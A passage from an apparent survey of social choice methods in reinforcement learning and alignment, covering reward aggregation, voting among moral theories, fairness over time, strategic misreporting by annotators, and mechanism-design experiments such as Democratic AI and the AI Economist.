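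The comparison's design partly determines its result. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the raw penalties, including the random multipliers, while the scoring removed the multipliers. A utilitarian rule applied to the rescaled returns would have been a more informative comparison, but the experiment didn't include one. The results do show how much arbitrary scales can distort a sum. If an agent's penalties were 40 times as large because an incident would hurt it 40 times as much, the utilitarian rule would be right to favour that agent, but the scoring would count this as a fault.

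Finding the plurality winner among policies is computationally hard, even approximately, and so is finding the winner under approval thresholds above 7/8. In the warehouse experiment, however, every rule ran in under ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

### Ethical theories as voters

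The agents in a small world can also represent ethical theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) considers a designer who is unsure which theory is right and gives each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory has its own reward function, and one system must act on all of them.

The researchers built four gridworlds from the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the system throws a switch that diverts it into one bystander. They drew X between 1 and 10. Their utilitarian reward function counts everyone harmed, so it gives −1 for switching and −X for doing nothing. Their deontological one counts only harm that the system causes, so it gives −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing.

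Adding these rewards, weighted by credence, brings back the scale problem. With equal credences, switching has the higher sum whenever X is above 2. But deontology has no natural unit, so the designer could just as well have written −10 for switching. Switching would then have the higher sum only if X were above 11, which never happens in this world.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions over the course of an episode. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. A separate neural network for each theory learns to spend the budget in the way that best serves that theory's reward function.

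In the classic world, both networks learned to use all their votes on their favourite action. The theory with the higher credence won regardless of the number of lives at stake, whether X was 2 or 10. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown in advance, the networks learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first. The insensitivity to stakes therefore comes partly from having only one decision to make.

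The second world adds the option of stopping the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The switch now diverts the trolley towards two people.

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reward | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological reward | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, switching is the natural compromise, since it is nearly the best option for both theories. Nash voting almost never chose it. The theory with even slightly more credence got its first choice every time. When the researchers trained the networks without information about which theory they were facing, compromises sometimes occurred, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the cause.

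The second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from the rewards. For each theory, the system takes each action's value relative to the average action, divides it by how much the theory's values typically vary, and multiplies the result by the credence in that theory. The typical variation is averaged over all the situations the system meets, so a decision with unusually high stakes under a theory still counts for more. This method responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

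Its weakness appears in the "doomsday" world, which adds an action that harms a great many people. The utilitarian reward for this action is −300 and the deontological one is −10. The system never takes the action, but adding it made the system do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched, which did not happen with Nash voting. The −300 greatly increases the variation in utilitarian values, and dividing by that variation shrinks the difference between hitting one person and hitting X. If we apply the formula to a single decision with five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 50% to 89%.

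The range of situations also affects when variance voting switches. In a simplified version of the classic world, with one decision per episode and equal credences, suppose the number of people on the track, X, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Variance voting then switches when X is more than about six. If X can go up to 100, it switches only when X is more than 58. Whether a system saves a given number of people would thus depend on which other situations its designers included in the training environment, which is hard to defend as a moral principle.

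The remaining world shows how standard Q-learning, a common way of estimating the value of actions, can go wrong. A guard protects the large man, and the system has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Q-learning assumes that the system will take the best available action next, which is false when several theories control the system. Utilitarian estimates could favour lying in order to push the man later, even though deontology will win the later vote and the lie will achieve nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman instead estimate values from the actions that the combined system actually takes.

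The experiments include only one run of each variant, and the paper describes its plots as qualitative. Training was often unstable under Nash voting. But most of the flaws follow from the arithmetic of the rules, so one clear case is enough to establish them. The experiments do not estimate how often such cases would occur in a realistic setting.

### How theories differ from people

Ecoffet and Lehman describe a theory's credence as its share of an imagined electorate and suggest that a survey of stakeholders could supply the credences. Mathematically, a theory with a credence of 0.3 is then the same as a camp with 30% of the voters. But a designer may believe that only one theory is true, whereas a camp of voters still has a claim to consideration if it is wrong. The designer can also calculate what a theory favours, which makes variance voting possible. She has to ask people what they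 favour or infer it, and they may misreport.

Theories are also harder to count than people, because a philosopher can split one theory into two by drawing a finer distinction. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 60% and deontology 40%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and its votes are the square root of the budget it spends. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 votes to 0.63. If deontology is then split into two versions, each with a credence of 20% and the same view of the case, they have 0.89 votes between them and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. Groups can also be split, so a system that gives votes to organisations or parties could have the same problem.

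Under a lottery, the system picks a theory at random, in proportion to its credence in each, and obeys it. No theory is shut out, including any that favours a catastrophic action. If such a theory has a credence of 0.1% and the system draws again at every decision, there is a 63% chance that the system will have taken the action within 1,000 decisions.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) object to applying credences from simple dilemmas to real decisions. People who favour utilitarian reasoning in a trolley problem do so knowing exactly what each action will lead to. Szabo and Modgil imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a store of insulin in a blockaded hospital. Whether the insulin will save more lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot is too limited to predict well. They propose lowering utilitarianism's weight only for the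 action whose consequences are uncertain.

This can make the system reject an option that scores higher under both theories. Suppose the insulin option scores 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, while the patient option scores 9 and 1. If the theories have equal weights of 0.5 for the patient option, but utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 and deontology 0.9 for the insulin option, the weighted totals are 5 for the patient and 2.8 for the insulin, so the system chooses the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data, and argue that it shows a limit of aggregation that ignores context. It could equally be a reason to account for uncertainty when estimating consequences rather than by changing the weights.

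### Fairness over time and chance

A rule for a single decision leaves open how to treat people over many decisions with uncertain results. Hall and colleagues show this with a task that two agents must complete twice. Each time, one agent can do it alone at a cost of 10, or they can split it at a cost of 8 each. The egalitarian rule minimises the larger of the two agents' costs, but a designer can apply it at each stage or to the totals, and to expected or actual costs.

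| Plan | Each stage, expected costs | Each stage, actual costs | Totals, expected costs | Totals, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One agent, then the other | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Flip a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Flip one coin to decide who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting the task is the best plan if the actual outcome of every stage has to be fair, but it is worst or tied for worst under two of the other three versions. Flipping a coin each time looks fair in expectation, but half the time the same agent does the task twice. The four versions always agree under the utilitarian rule, because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums.

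Researchers disagree about whether to apply the rule to expected returns or to each outcome before averaging. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it must apply to expected returns, because averaging the welfare of individual outcomes cannot guarantee fairness. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) argues that expected returns suit a policy that runs many times, since luck can even out, but that the welfare of each outcome matters more when the policy runs once. The second view seems more convincing, because an agent that has lost two coin flips gets little from having had an equal chance unless there are more rounds to come.

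In a larger simulation, Hall and colleagues divided four spare buses between a city and a suburb over seven days, with random surges in city demand and random breakdowns. The egalitarian rule was designed to equalise the waiting time the buses saved in each place. When applied to each day's actual results, it gave the suburb more buses on days of high city demand, because each bus saved more time in the city and the suburb needed more buses to match. Over the week, this left both places worse off than the other versions did. The two versions based on expected savings came close to equality in a typical week but left a large gap when city demand was high every day. Only the version based on actual totals greatly reduced the gap in both kinds of week, by compensating whichever place had fallen behind.

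If agents are to be compensated for past losses, the best action depends on who has already borne them, which an ordinary state does not record. Hall and colleagues add each agent's running total to the state, but this makes the problem much larger. A simpler solution is to have agents take turns on a fixed schedule. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses Cleanup, a gridworld in which agents collect apples but some of them must spend time cleaning. One language model acts as a researcher and rewrites the instructions that another uses to write the agents' policies. When the goal was to raise the lowest individual return, the researcher model added instructions to rotate the cleaning among all the agents, using a formula based on each agent's number and the time step. Its instructions gave the example of eight agents earning 200 each while two lose 100 each, which produces a high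 average of 140 even though two agents do badly.

Most of these worlds also assume that everyone is equally patient. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and studies one system acting for several people who discount the future at different rates. If one person values a reward 10% less for each step of delay and another 50% less, a reward of 10 five steps away is worth 5.9 to the first and only 0.3 to the second. A system that maximises the sum of these discounted values will tend to serve the impatient person early and the patient one later, so the best action can depend on the time step as well as the state.

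### Choosing the rule and finding the rewards

Much recent work on fair reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are comparable between people and studies how to balance the total reward against its distribution. *FairDICE* (2025) controls this balance with one parameter, α. The rule is close to utilitarian when α is near 0, becomes Nash welfare at 1 and approaches the egalitarian rule as α grows. Its tests include the classic Four-Room gridworld and randomly generated decision processes. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the same family of rules to teams of agents that act together. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another family, which sorts people from worst to best off and takes a weighted sum of their returns. These methods help a designer who has already decided how much inequality to accept.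 They cannot determine which value of α a particular group would accept, and rescaling one person's rewards can still change the result.

The same methods can extend to text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds the next token. The method assigns probabilities to candidate statements to maximise Nash welfare, then generates text according to those probabilities. The task seems much more realistic than a gridworld, but the method still needs a number for how much each person values each statement.

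Outside a simulation, somebody has to measure or estimate people's utilities. To study aggregation by itself, Alamdari and colleagues assume that a system has already learned every agent's reward function accurately. Hall and colleagues ask how good a substitute for people's true costs has to be. For the utilitarian rule, the substitute must generally measure everyone's gains and losses in the same unit. Nash welfare, however, gives the right ranking even if each person's gains over the worst case are multiplied by a different unknown factor. In Hall and colleagues' example, a grid operator has to limit how much solar power households feed into the grid, but does not know what a unit of exported power is worth to each household. If that worth is constant for each household, and exporting nothing is the worst case, the operator can apply Nash welfare correctly using only metered exports.

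## Games in which simulated people can misreport what they want

Three people share a room with an automatic thermostat. They want 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the system sets the temperature to the average of their reports. If all three are honest, the room is at 21 degrees. But the third person can raise the average to 25 by reporting 37. Under the median rule, which picks the middle report, the room stays at 20 degrees whether she reports 25 or 37. She could change the median only by reporting less than 20, which would make the room colder.

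A simulation with truthful agents would not show how misreporting affects each rule. Suppose researchers score each rule by adding up the squared gaps between the temperature it chooses and the temperature each person actually wants, so that lower is better. With honest reports, averaging scores 26 and the median scores 29. If the third person reports 37, averaging scores 74 and the median still scores 29. Alamdari and colleagues' warehouse experiment also uses truthful agents, so it cannot show which of its rules would still work well if agents misreported.

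The other two people may respond. If the thermostat accepts only reports from 10 to 30, the first person will report 10, the second 20 and the third 30, which gives 20 degrees. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The first and third people have exaggerated as much as they can, but the temperature is the same as the median of honest reports. Without limits there is no equilibrium, because the first and third would keep making their reports more extreme to counter each other.

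A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces the median result to the economist Hervé Moulin. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and even people who coordinate their reports cannot all gain. Gibbard's theorem shows that no comparable rule exists for unrestricted preferences. The median also doesn't depend on how far the other reports are from it, so the room would stay at 20 degrees even if the third person really wanted 37.

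### Acting before the machine does

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, which the machine does not know at the start. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016. The person has no reason to mislead the machine, because it will act on her behalf using whatever it learns. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to several people with different reward functions. The machine maximises a combination of these, such as their sum, but each person cares only about her own, so someone may gain by acting as if she wanted something else.

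In one version, the machine learns from demonstrations in a gridworld. It looks for rewards that would make its behaviour match the average of the demonstrations on certain features, such as how often they visit each kind of square. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows how a strategic person can exploit this. With N people, she multiplies her ideal feature counts by N, subtracts everyone else's, and demonstrates the closest behaviour she can. The same formula gives the false report to the thermostat: 3 × 25 − 18 − 20 = 37. An algorithm can find the demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent misreporting.

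The bandit version is simpler. A bandit is a decision problem with a fixed set of actions, called arms, and choosing one is called pulling it. Each person knows the fixed reward she gets from each arm, and her rewards across all the arms add up to 1. Each person first makes T pulls. The machine observes which arms people pull but not their rewards, and then pulls one arm on behalf of everyone. In one variant, it counts the arm each person pulled most often as her vote and pulls the arm with the most votes.

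Lying is costly here because a person has to pull arms that pay her less. Suppose three arms are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to her. To make the second arm look like her favourite, she must pull arms other than her favourite more than half the time, losing at least 0.1 each time. The machine's action is worth at most 0.5 to her. With 11 pulls, a successful lie takes at least six false ones and costs at least 0.6, so it cannot pay. In general, people's actions reveal their true favourites if

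T > 2 × (value of the best arm) / (gap between the best and next-best arms).

When this condition holds for everyone, each person's best strategy is to show her true favourite, whatever the others do. The condition guarantees only that she pulls her favourite arm more often than any other. In this example, she pulls it at least 90% of the time only if T exceeds 50.

The December paper gives a condition under which honest action is best under any aggregation rule. Let β be the weight a person puts on the direct results of her own actions, relative to the results of the machine's. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, honest action is best once β exceeds M. For a single decision, this is because she loses at least β by acting dishonestly and can gain at most M from the machine's response. If rewards can be fractions, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best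 and next-best options, so one nearly indifferent person can make the threshold very large. In a gridworld simulation with one honest and one strategic person, the strategic one became honest when β was above 100, and the sum of their rewards from the machine's behaviour rose significantly.

A smaller cost also helps. Take a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking. A voter can gain by deserting her favourite only if the other two split between her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. With rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the lie gains her about 0.07. If she also has to take the second option herself once, she loses 0.1, so honesty is better. With rewards of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, she would still lie. Across all possible sets of rewards, the share that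 makes lying worthwhile falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The earlier paper gives the size of this fall as 1/9, but the calculation here makes it 2/9.)

Even honest actions reveal only people's favourites. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another, the second option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the machine carry out a person's chosen action only if she has not chosen it before, which leads her to choose options in order of preference. The machine then learns more about her ranking, but not how much she values each option.

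They suggest that the same logic explains the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. They think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. An annotator who marks the worse of two responses as better usually loses nothing directly, so ordinary RLHF is probably close to β = 0.

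### Averaging moral preferences

In the Moral Machine project, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Noothigattu and colleagues later proposed giving each participant a preference vector of weights on features of the outcomes, then averaging the vectors. The car would choose the outcome with the higher weighted score. As with Freedman's jurors, only the direction of the vector matters.

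Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for two groups, assuming that members of the same group all agree with one another. The minority makes up a share α of the population, and every reported vector has the same length. If the outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, two vectors at right angles rank half of all pairs differently, and opposite vectors rank every pair differently.

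Even with honest reports, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes, and it does worse the more the groups disagree. With strategic reports, the majority can always choose a vector that brings the average exactly into line with its true preferences. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)). An equilibrium in which neither group randomises exists exactly when

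angle between the groups' true vectors < 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

In every such equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, the limit is about 155°. These results come from the formulas.

| Angle between the groups' true vectors | Disputes the minority wins, honest reports | Disputes the minority wins, strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | none |
| 90° | 26% | none |
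| 150° | 13% | none |
| 170° | 4% | no equilibrium |

When the two groups' true vectors are 90° apart, the minority does best by reporting its true vector. The majority misreports by tilting its report about 25° away from the minority, which cuts the minority's share from 26% to zero. When the groups are almost opposed and similar in size, each always wants to change its report in response to the other's, so the analysis doesn't determine who wins.

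Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. That is a lot to expect a survey participant to know. In a survey of millions, one person's report also barely moves the average, so she has little reason to work out the best lie. The result seems more relevant to a small panel of stakeholders or an organised campaign.

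Neither obvious replacement is very attractive. Taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof, but if people fall into two groups that each agree internally, the majority gets its way on every weight the groups disagree about, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person, is also strategyproof and gives the minority its proportional share on average, but economists have long objected that it leaves too much to chance.

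### Strategic annotators

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in RLHF. Each annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and she can answer every comparison as if her weights were different. In one example, response a has 0.5 of each of two features, while response b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both answer honestly, a has the larger total reward across the two annotators, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the total for a falls to 0.5 and the system picks b, which raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar example shows that an annotator can also gain by misreporting when the system maximises the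 lowest reward instead.

Strategyproof methods, however, can lose welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total welfare of 9.9, but a method that always picks one particular annotator's favourite achieves only about 1. Typical losses could be much smaller than the worst case.

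To do better, they assume that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Each feature is then a separate choice along a line, like the thermostat setting, and their method uses the median of the annotators' estimated weights. The method estimates these weights from noisy comparisons, so honesty is only approximately the best strategy. Quadrupling the number of comparisons each annotator makes halves the bound on what anyone can gain by lying. The independence assumption is strong, since an answer cannot, for example, be both very short and complete.

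The proof that this method approaches the best possible welfare also assumes that the median and mean of many annotators' weights are nearly equal. That is reasonable if the weights are spread symmetrically, but it fails for the admissions chatbot, where the median value of seeing the grant information is −1 and the mean is 1.2. The method would therefore leave the information out no matter how much data it had. The paper has no experiments, and a simulation with lopsided preferences could have exposed the problem.

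Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They show that voting separately on each query the system will face is strategyproof. Each person's report counts only as a vote for one of two responses, so exaggerating has no effect. Like the median, this method ignores how much people care. They also prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare they would get under random dictatorship, without handing control to one person. Their analysis does not account for errors in estimating people's reported weights.

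Honesty is easier to encourage when there is a correct answer. Hao and Duan study a navigation service that asks drivers whether a route is congested and later checks their answers against road sensors. Drivers want influence, and the service gives more weight to those who have been accurate, so honest reporting becomes their best strategy. Over T rounds, the total shortfall compared with following the most accurate driver grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the service instead takes the median of the reports, the average shortfall need not shrink, because the median never gives full weight to the best driver. This solution does not extend to disagreements about values, such as those over abortion, because no sensor can check the answers.

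Payments can encourage people to report truthfully even when there is no correct answer to check their reports against. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each participant for the loss she causes the others. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to resource allocation based on people's comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

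### How real people might behave

The proofs assume full rationality, which is probably the assumption that real people are most likely to break. Some results depend on it more than others. The averaging equilibrium requires both groups to anticipate each other and calculate their best reports. Under a strategyproof rule, a person only has to recognise that honesty is safe, though she may still lie if she doesn't believe it. An example of a profitable lie is weaker evidence of how real people would behave, because it doesn't show how many would notice the opportunity. Researchers can test whether a mechanism works with real people by training it on rational players and then running it with human ones, as they have done in economic games.

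There is some evidence that people misreport when they have something to gain. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and crowdworkers who falsely claim experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. These people wanted influence or money, rather than to change an AI system's values.

Simulated agents can also be too bad at lying to test a mechanism properly. Some researchers who train neural networks to run auctions use an automated search for profitable lies to estimate regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. An and Du warn that the search can miss the best lie, so a mechanism may seem safe in training and fail against a stronger search. A failed search, unlike a proof of strategyproofness, does not rule out a profitable lie.

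Other annotators may have no strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention alongside strategic and ideological motives. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a settled opinion or form one on the spot. A strategyproof rule cannot fix this, because these people have no true preference to report. In the same paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data changed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

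## Economic games with learned copies of human players

Some researchers record people playing a game and train virtual players to imitate them, instead of assuming that people are rational. They then search for the mechanism (the rule that turns players' choices into payments) that works best with the virtual players, and try it on new people. This last step directly tests transfer, meaning whether a simulated result also holds among real people.

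Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) carried out the whole procedure at the AI company DeepMind in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Their game is about dividing money among players with different interests in how it is divided. Voting is the aggregation rule, since the researchers looked for the mechanism that most players would choose after trying it. The search took about ten million simulated games, far too many to run with people.

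### Four players and a common fund

Each game has ten rounds. In every round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and three "tail" players each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the condition. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides it among the four players.

If everyone gets an equal share, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 coins. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group would earn 60% more if everyone contributed everything.

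Koster and colleagues first measured how 756 people behaved under three mechanisms named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian mechanism divides the fund equally. The libertarian mechanism pays each player 1.6 times her own contribution. The liberal egalitarian mechanism divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of her endowment that each player contributed, so starting with fewer coins does not reduce a player's share. Suppose the head player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and each of the three tail players contributes all 4 of hers. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The strict egalitarian mechanism then pays every player 6.8 coins. The libertarian mechanism pays the head player 8 coins and each tail player 6.4, while the liberal egalitarian mechanism pays the head player about 3.9 and each tail player about 7.8.

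| Mechanism | Head player (contributed 5 of 10) | Each tail player (contributed 4 of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three belong to a family of mechanisms with two parameters, v and w, which run from 0 to 1:

payout = v × (relative part) + (1 − v) × (absolute part)

absolute part = 1.6 × [w × own contribution + (1 − w) × average contribution of the others]

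relative part = 1.6 × (C/P) × [w × own fraction + (1 − w) × average fraction of the others]

C is the sum of the four contributions, and P is the sum of the four fractions. The parameter w sets how much a player's payout depends on her own contribution, and v sets whether the mechanism counts coins or fractions. The libertarian mechanism has w = 1 and v = 0, and the liberal egalitarian one has w = 1 and v = 1. The strict egalitarian mechanism has w = 1/4, which gives everyone the same payout whatever v is.

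People's contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian mechanism and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian mechanism, tail players learned to contribute more but head players did not, and head players gave less when the others were poorer. Head players have a reason to hold back under this formula. If the tail players in the example contribute everything, the head player gets back only about 0.67 coins for the first coin she contributes. To be popular, a mechanism has to satisfy the tail players, who have three of the four votes, without discouraging the head player, who has the most to contribute.

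### How the training works

The virtual players are small neural networks with a memory of earlier rounds. Each network takes all four players' endowments and their latest contributions and payouts as input, and outputs a probability for each number of coins the player might contribute next. The supplement to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) lists 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies as training data. The researchers checked the networks against 384 new people, who played under some endowments missing from the training data.

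In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their total payout divided by their endowment. Virtual players also vote, choosing between two mechanisms according to the Bradley–Terry model, with 1.4 times this ratio as the reward. A player whose total payout over the ten rounds is one endowment higher under one mechanism would vote for that mechanism about 80% of the time.

Another network designs the mechanism. It takes the current endowments and contributions as inputs and outputs the four players' shares of the fund. In each of 10,000 training steps, the researchers simulated 512 games under the network's current mechanism and 512 under a rival, then adjusted the network to win more votes from the virtual players. The rival was the liberal egalitarian mechanism, which had beaten every other mechanism sampled from the family in a tournament among virtual players. The tournament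 produced no majority cycles. After testing the resulting mechanism on people, the researchers added the new games to the training data and repeated the process.

The final mechanism resembles the liberal egalitarian one, because payouts depend mainly on the fraction of their endowment that players contribute. However, players who contribute less than about half of their endowment get almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for free riders, who keep their own coins and benefit from other players' contributions.

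### How people voted

Groups of four people played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten under the learned mechanism and ten under one of the three baselines, with the order of the last two blocks varied. Each person then voted for the mechanism they wanted to play again for money. The chance that a mechanism was used in the final rounds equalled its share of the four votes. Under this rule, called random dictatorship, nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

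The learned mechanism won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian mechanism, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. The paper gives the number of participants as 2,508, but this seems to omit the 776 people who compared the learned mechanism with the strict egalitarian one. The preprint's table contains 3,284 votes, and only that number fits the paper's total of 4,776 people in its first three experiments. (The table also has slightly more votes in the liberal egalitarian comparison than the text does, which would lower 54.5% to 53.8%.)

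The same supplement lists the votes by endowment, next to the shares that the virtual players predicted. The predictions are in brackets.

| Coins for each tail player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% (60.5%) | 62.2% (60.6%) | 43.5% (51.3%) |
| 4 | 70.3% (61.7%) | 66.7% (54.6%) | 51.8% (51.0%) |
| 6 | 62.8% (64.4%) | 58.3% (53.0%) | 58.2% (51.6%) |
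| 8 | 68.8% (64.2%) | 57.5% (52.3%) | 51.1% (51.5%) |
| 10 | 70.7% (67.5%) | 59.8% (52.1%) | 64.5% (51.9%) |

The virtual players predicted that the learned mechanism would win in all 15 cases, and it won among human players in 14. The predicted vote shares were off by between five and six percentage points on average. Some of this error is due to chance. When all endowments are equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian formulas give identical payouts, yet the learned mechanism got 59.8% of the vote against one and 64.5% against the other, so differences of five points between cases mean little.

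The exception is the most unequal condition, in which tail players get 2 coins each. The learned mechanism got only 43.5% of the vote there against its strongest rival, the liberal egalitarian mechanism, and may really have been less popular. Koster and colleagues combine this condition with the next most unequal one and report a vote share of 47.4%, which does not differ reliably from half.

The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour, having them divide the fund among virtual players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In new groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, 62.4% of people preferred the learned mechanism to the human referee. The human referees were more reluctant than the mechanism to give the head player a low payout, and they rewarded tail players too little for contributing most of their few coins. The researchers delayed the mechanism's decisions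 to about human speed, so people were probably not just voting for the faster referee.

### Rational players instead of imitations

To test whether they needed the human recordings or could simply assume that people maximise their earnings, Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism in the same way, but on rational players. According to the preprint's supplement, each of these players knew the mechanism exactly and started with a random level of generosity. After every round, the player changed its contribution in the direction that would most increase its immediate earnings, assuming that the others would not change theirs.

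In a new experiment with 736 people, 57.2% preferred the mechanism trained on imitations of human players to the one trained on rational players. The latter had learned to pay mainly the tail players when endowments were unequal, which looks like a good way to win three votes out of four. But real head players quickly stopped contributing, and the group earned less. The paper does not establish why this policy looked better in training. One possible reason is that players who know the exact formula can respond to small incentives that people would miss because they have to learn the mechanism by playing.

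With equal endowments, the two mechanisms were almost identical, and 47.9% of people voted for the one trained on imitations. Its vote share was about 53% when tail players had 2 or 4 coins and about 66% when they had 6 or 8. This does not fully fit the explanation. A head player who stops contributing should do the most damage when she holds most of the money, so we might expect the rational version to lose most heavily under extreme inequality. Perhaps tail players with 2 coins were content with a large share of a small fund.

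Koster and colleagues' experiment compared two models of how people contribute, and the imitative one worked better for unequal groups. This result supports a narrower claim than their statement that human data "may be crucial" for designing mechanisms with AI. The rational players considered only the current round, and players who planned ahead might have led to a better mechanism. They also voted according to the formula from the human pilots, so even the rational version used some human data.

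### An economy without human data

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known simulation with purely reward-seeking agents, built mainly at Salesforce. Simulated workers in a gridworld gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Another learning system, the planner, sets the income tax rates, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. Each worker starts with no knowledge of the world and learns to increase its own utility by trial and error, rather than from recordings of people.

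The later version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), gives the utility formula. With C for a worker's coins and L for her total labour, it is

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where η is a positive number that sets how quickly extra coins lose value. The planner maximises either the product of equality and productivity or a sum of utilities that gives more weight to people with low incomes. Both sides learn at once, which makes training unstable, because every change in tax rates changes what is best for the workers. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

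In an economy with a single decision, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is known to be optimal in that case. In the gridworld of the 2020 paper, the planner improved the balance of equality and productivity by 16% compared with the Saez formula. Its taxes also remained effective when workers learned to shift income between tax years to pay less.

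Zheng and colleagues then tried a learned tax policy on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The policy, designed without human data, achieved a balance similar to that of the established Saez formula, so the 16% improvement did not carry over to people. It did better than the formula on the measure of welfare that favours low incomes. The 2020 paper calls this only a preliminary suggestion that the method could apply more widely, and the 2021 version says that its conclusions are not meant for any real economy. The follow-up *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) also does not endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

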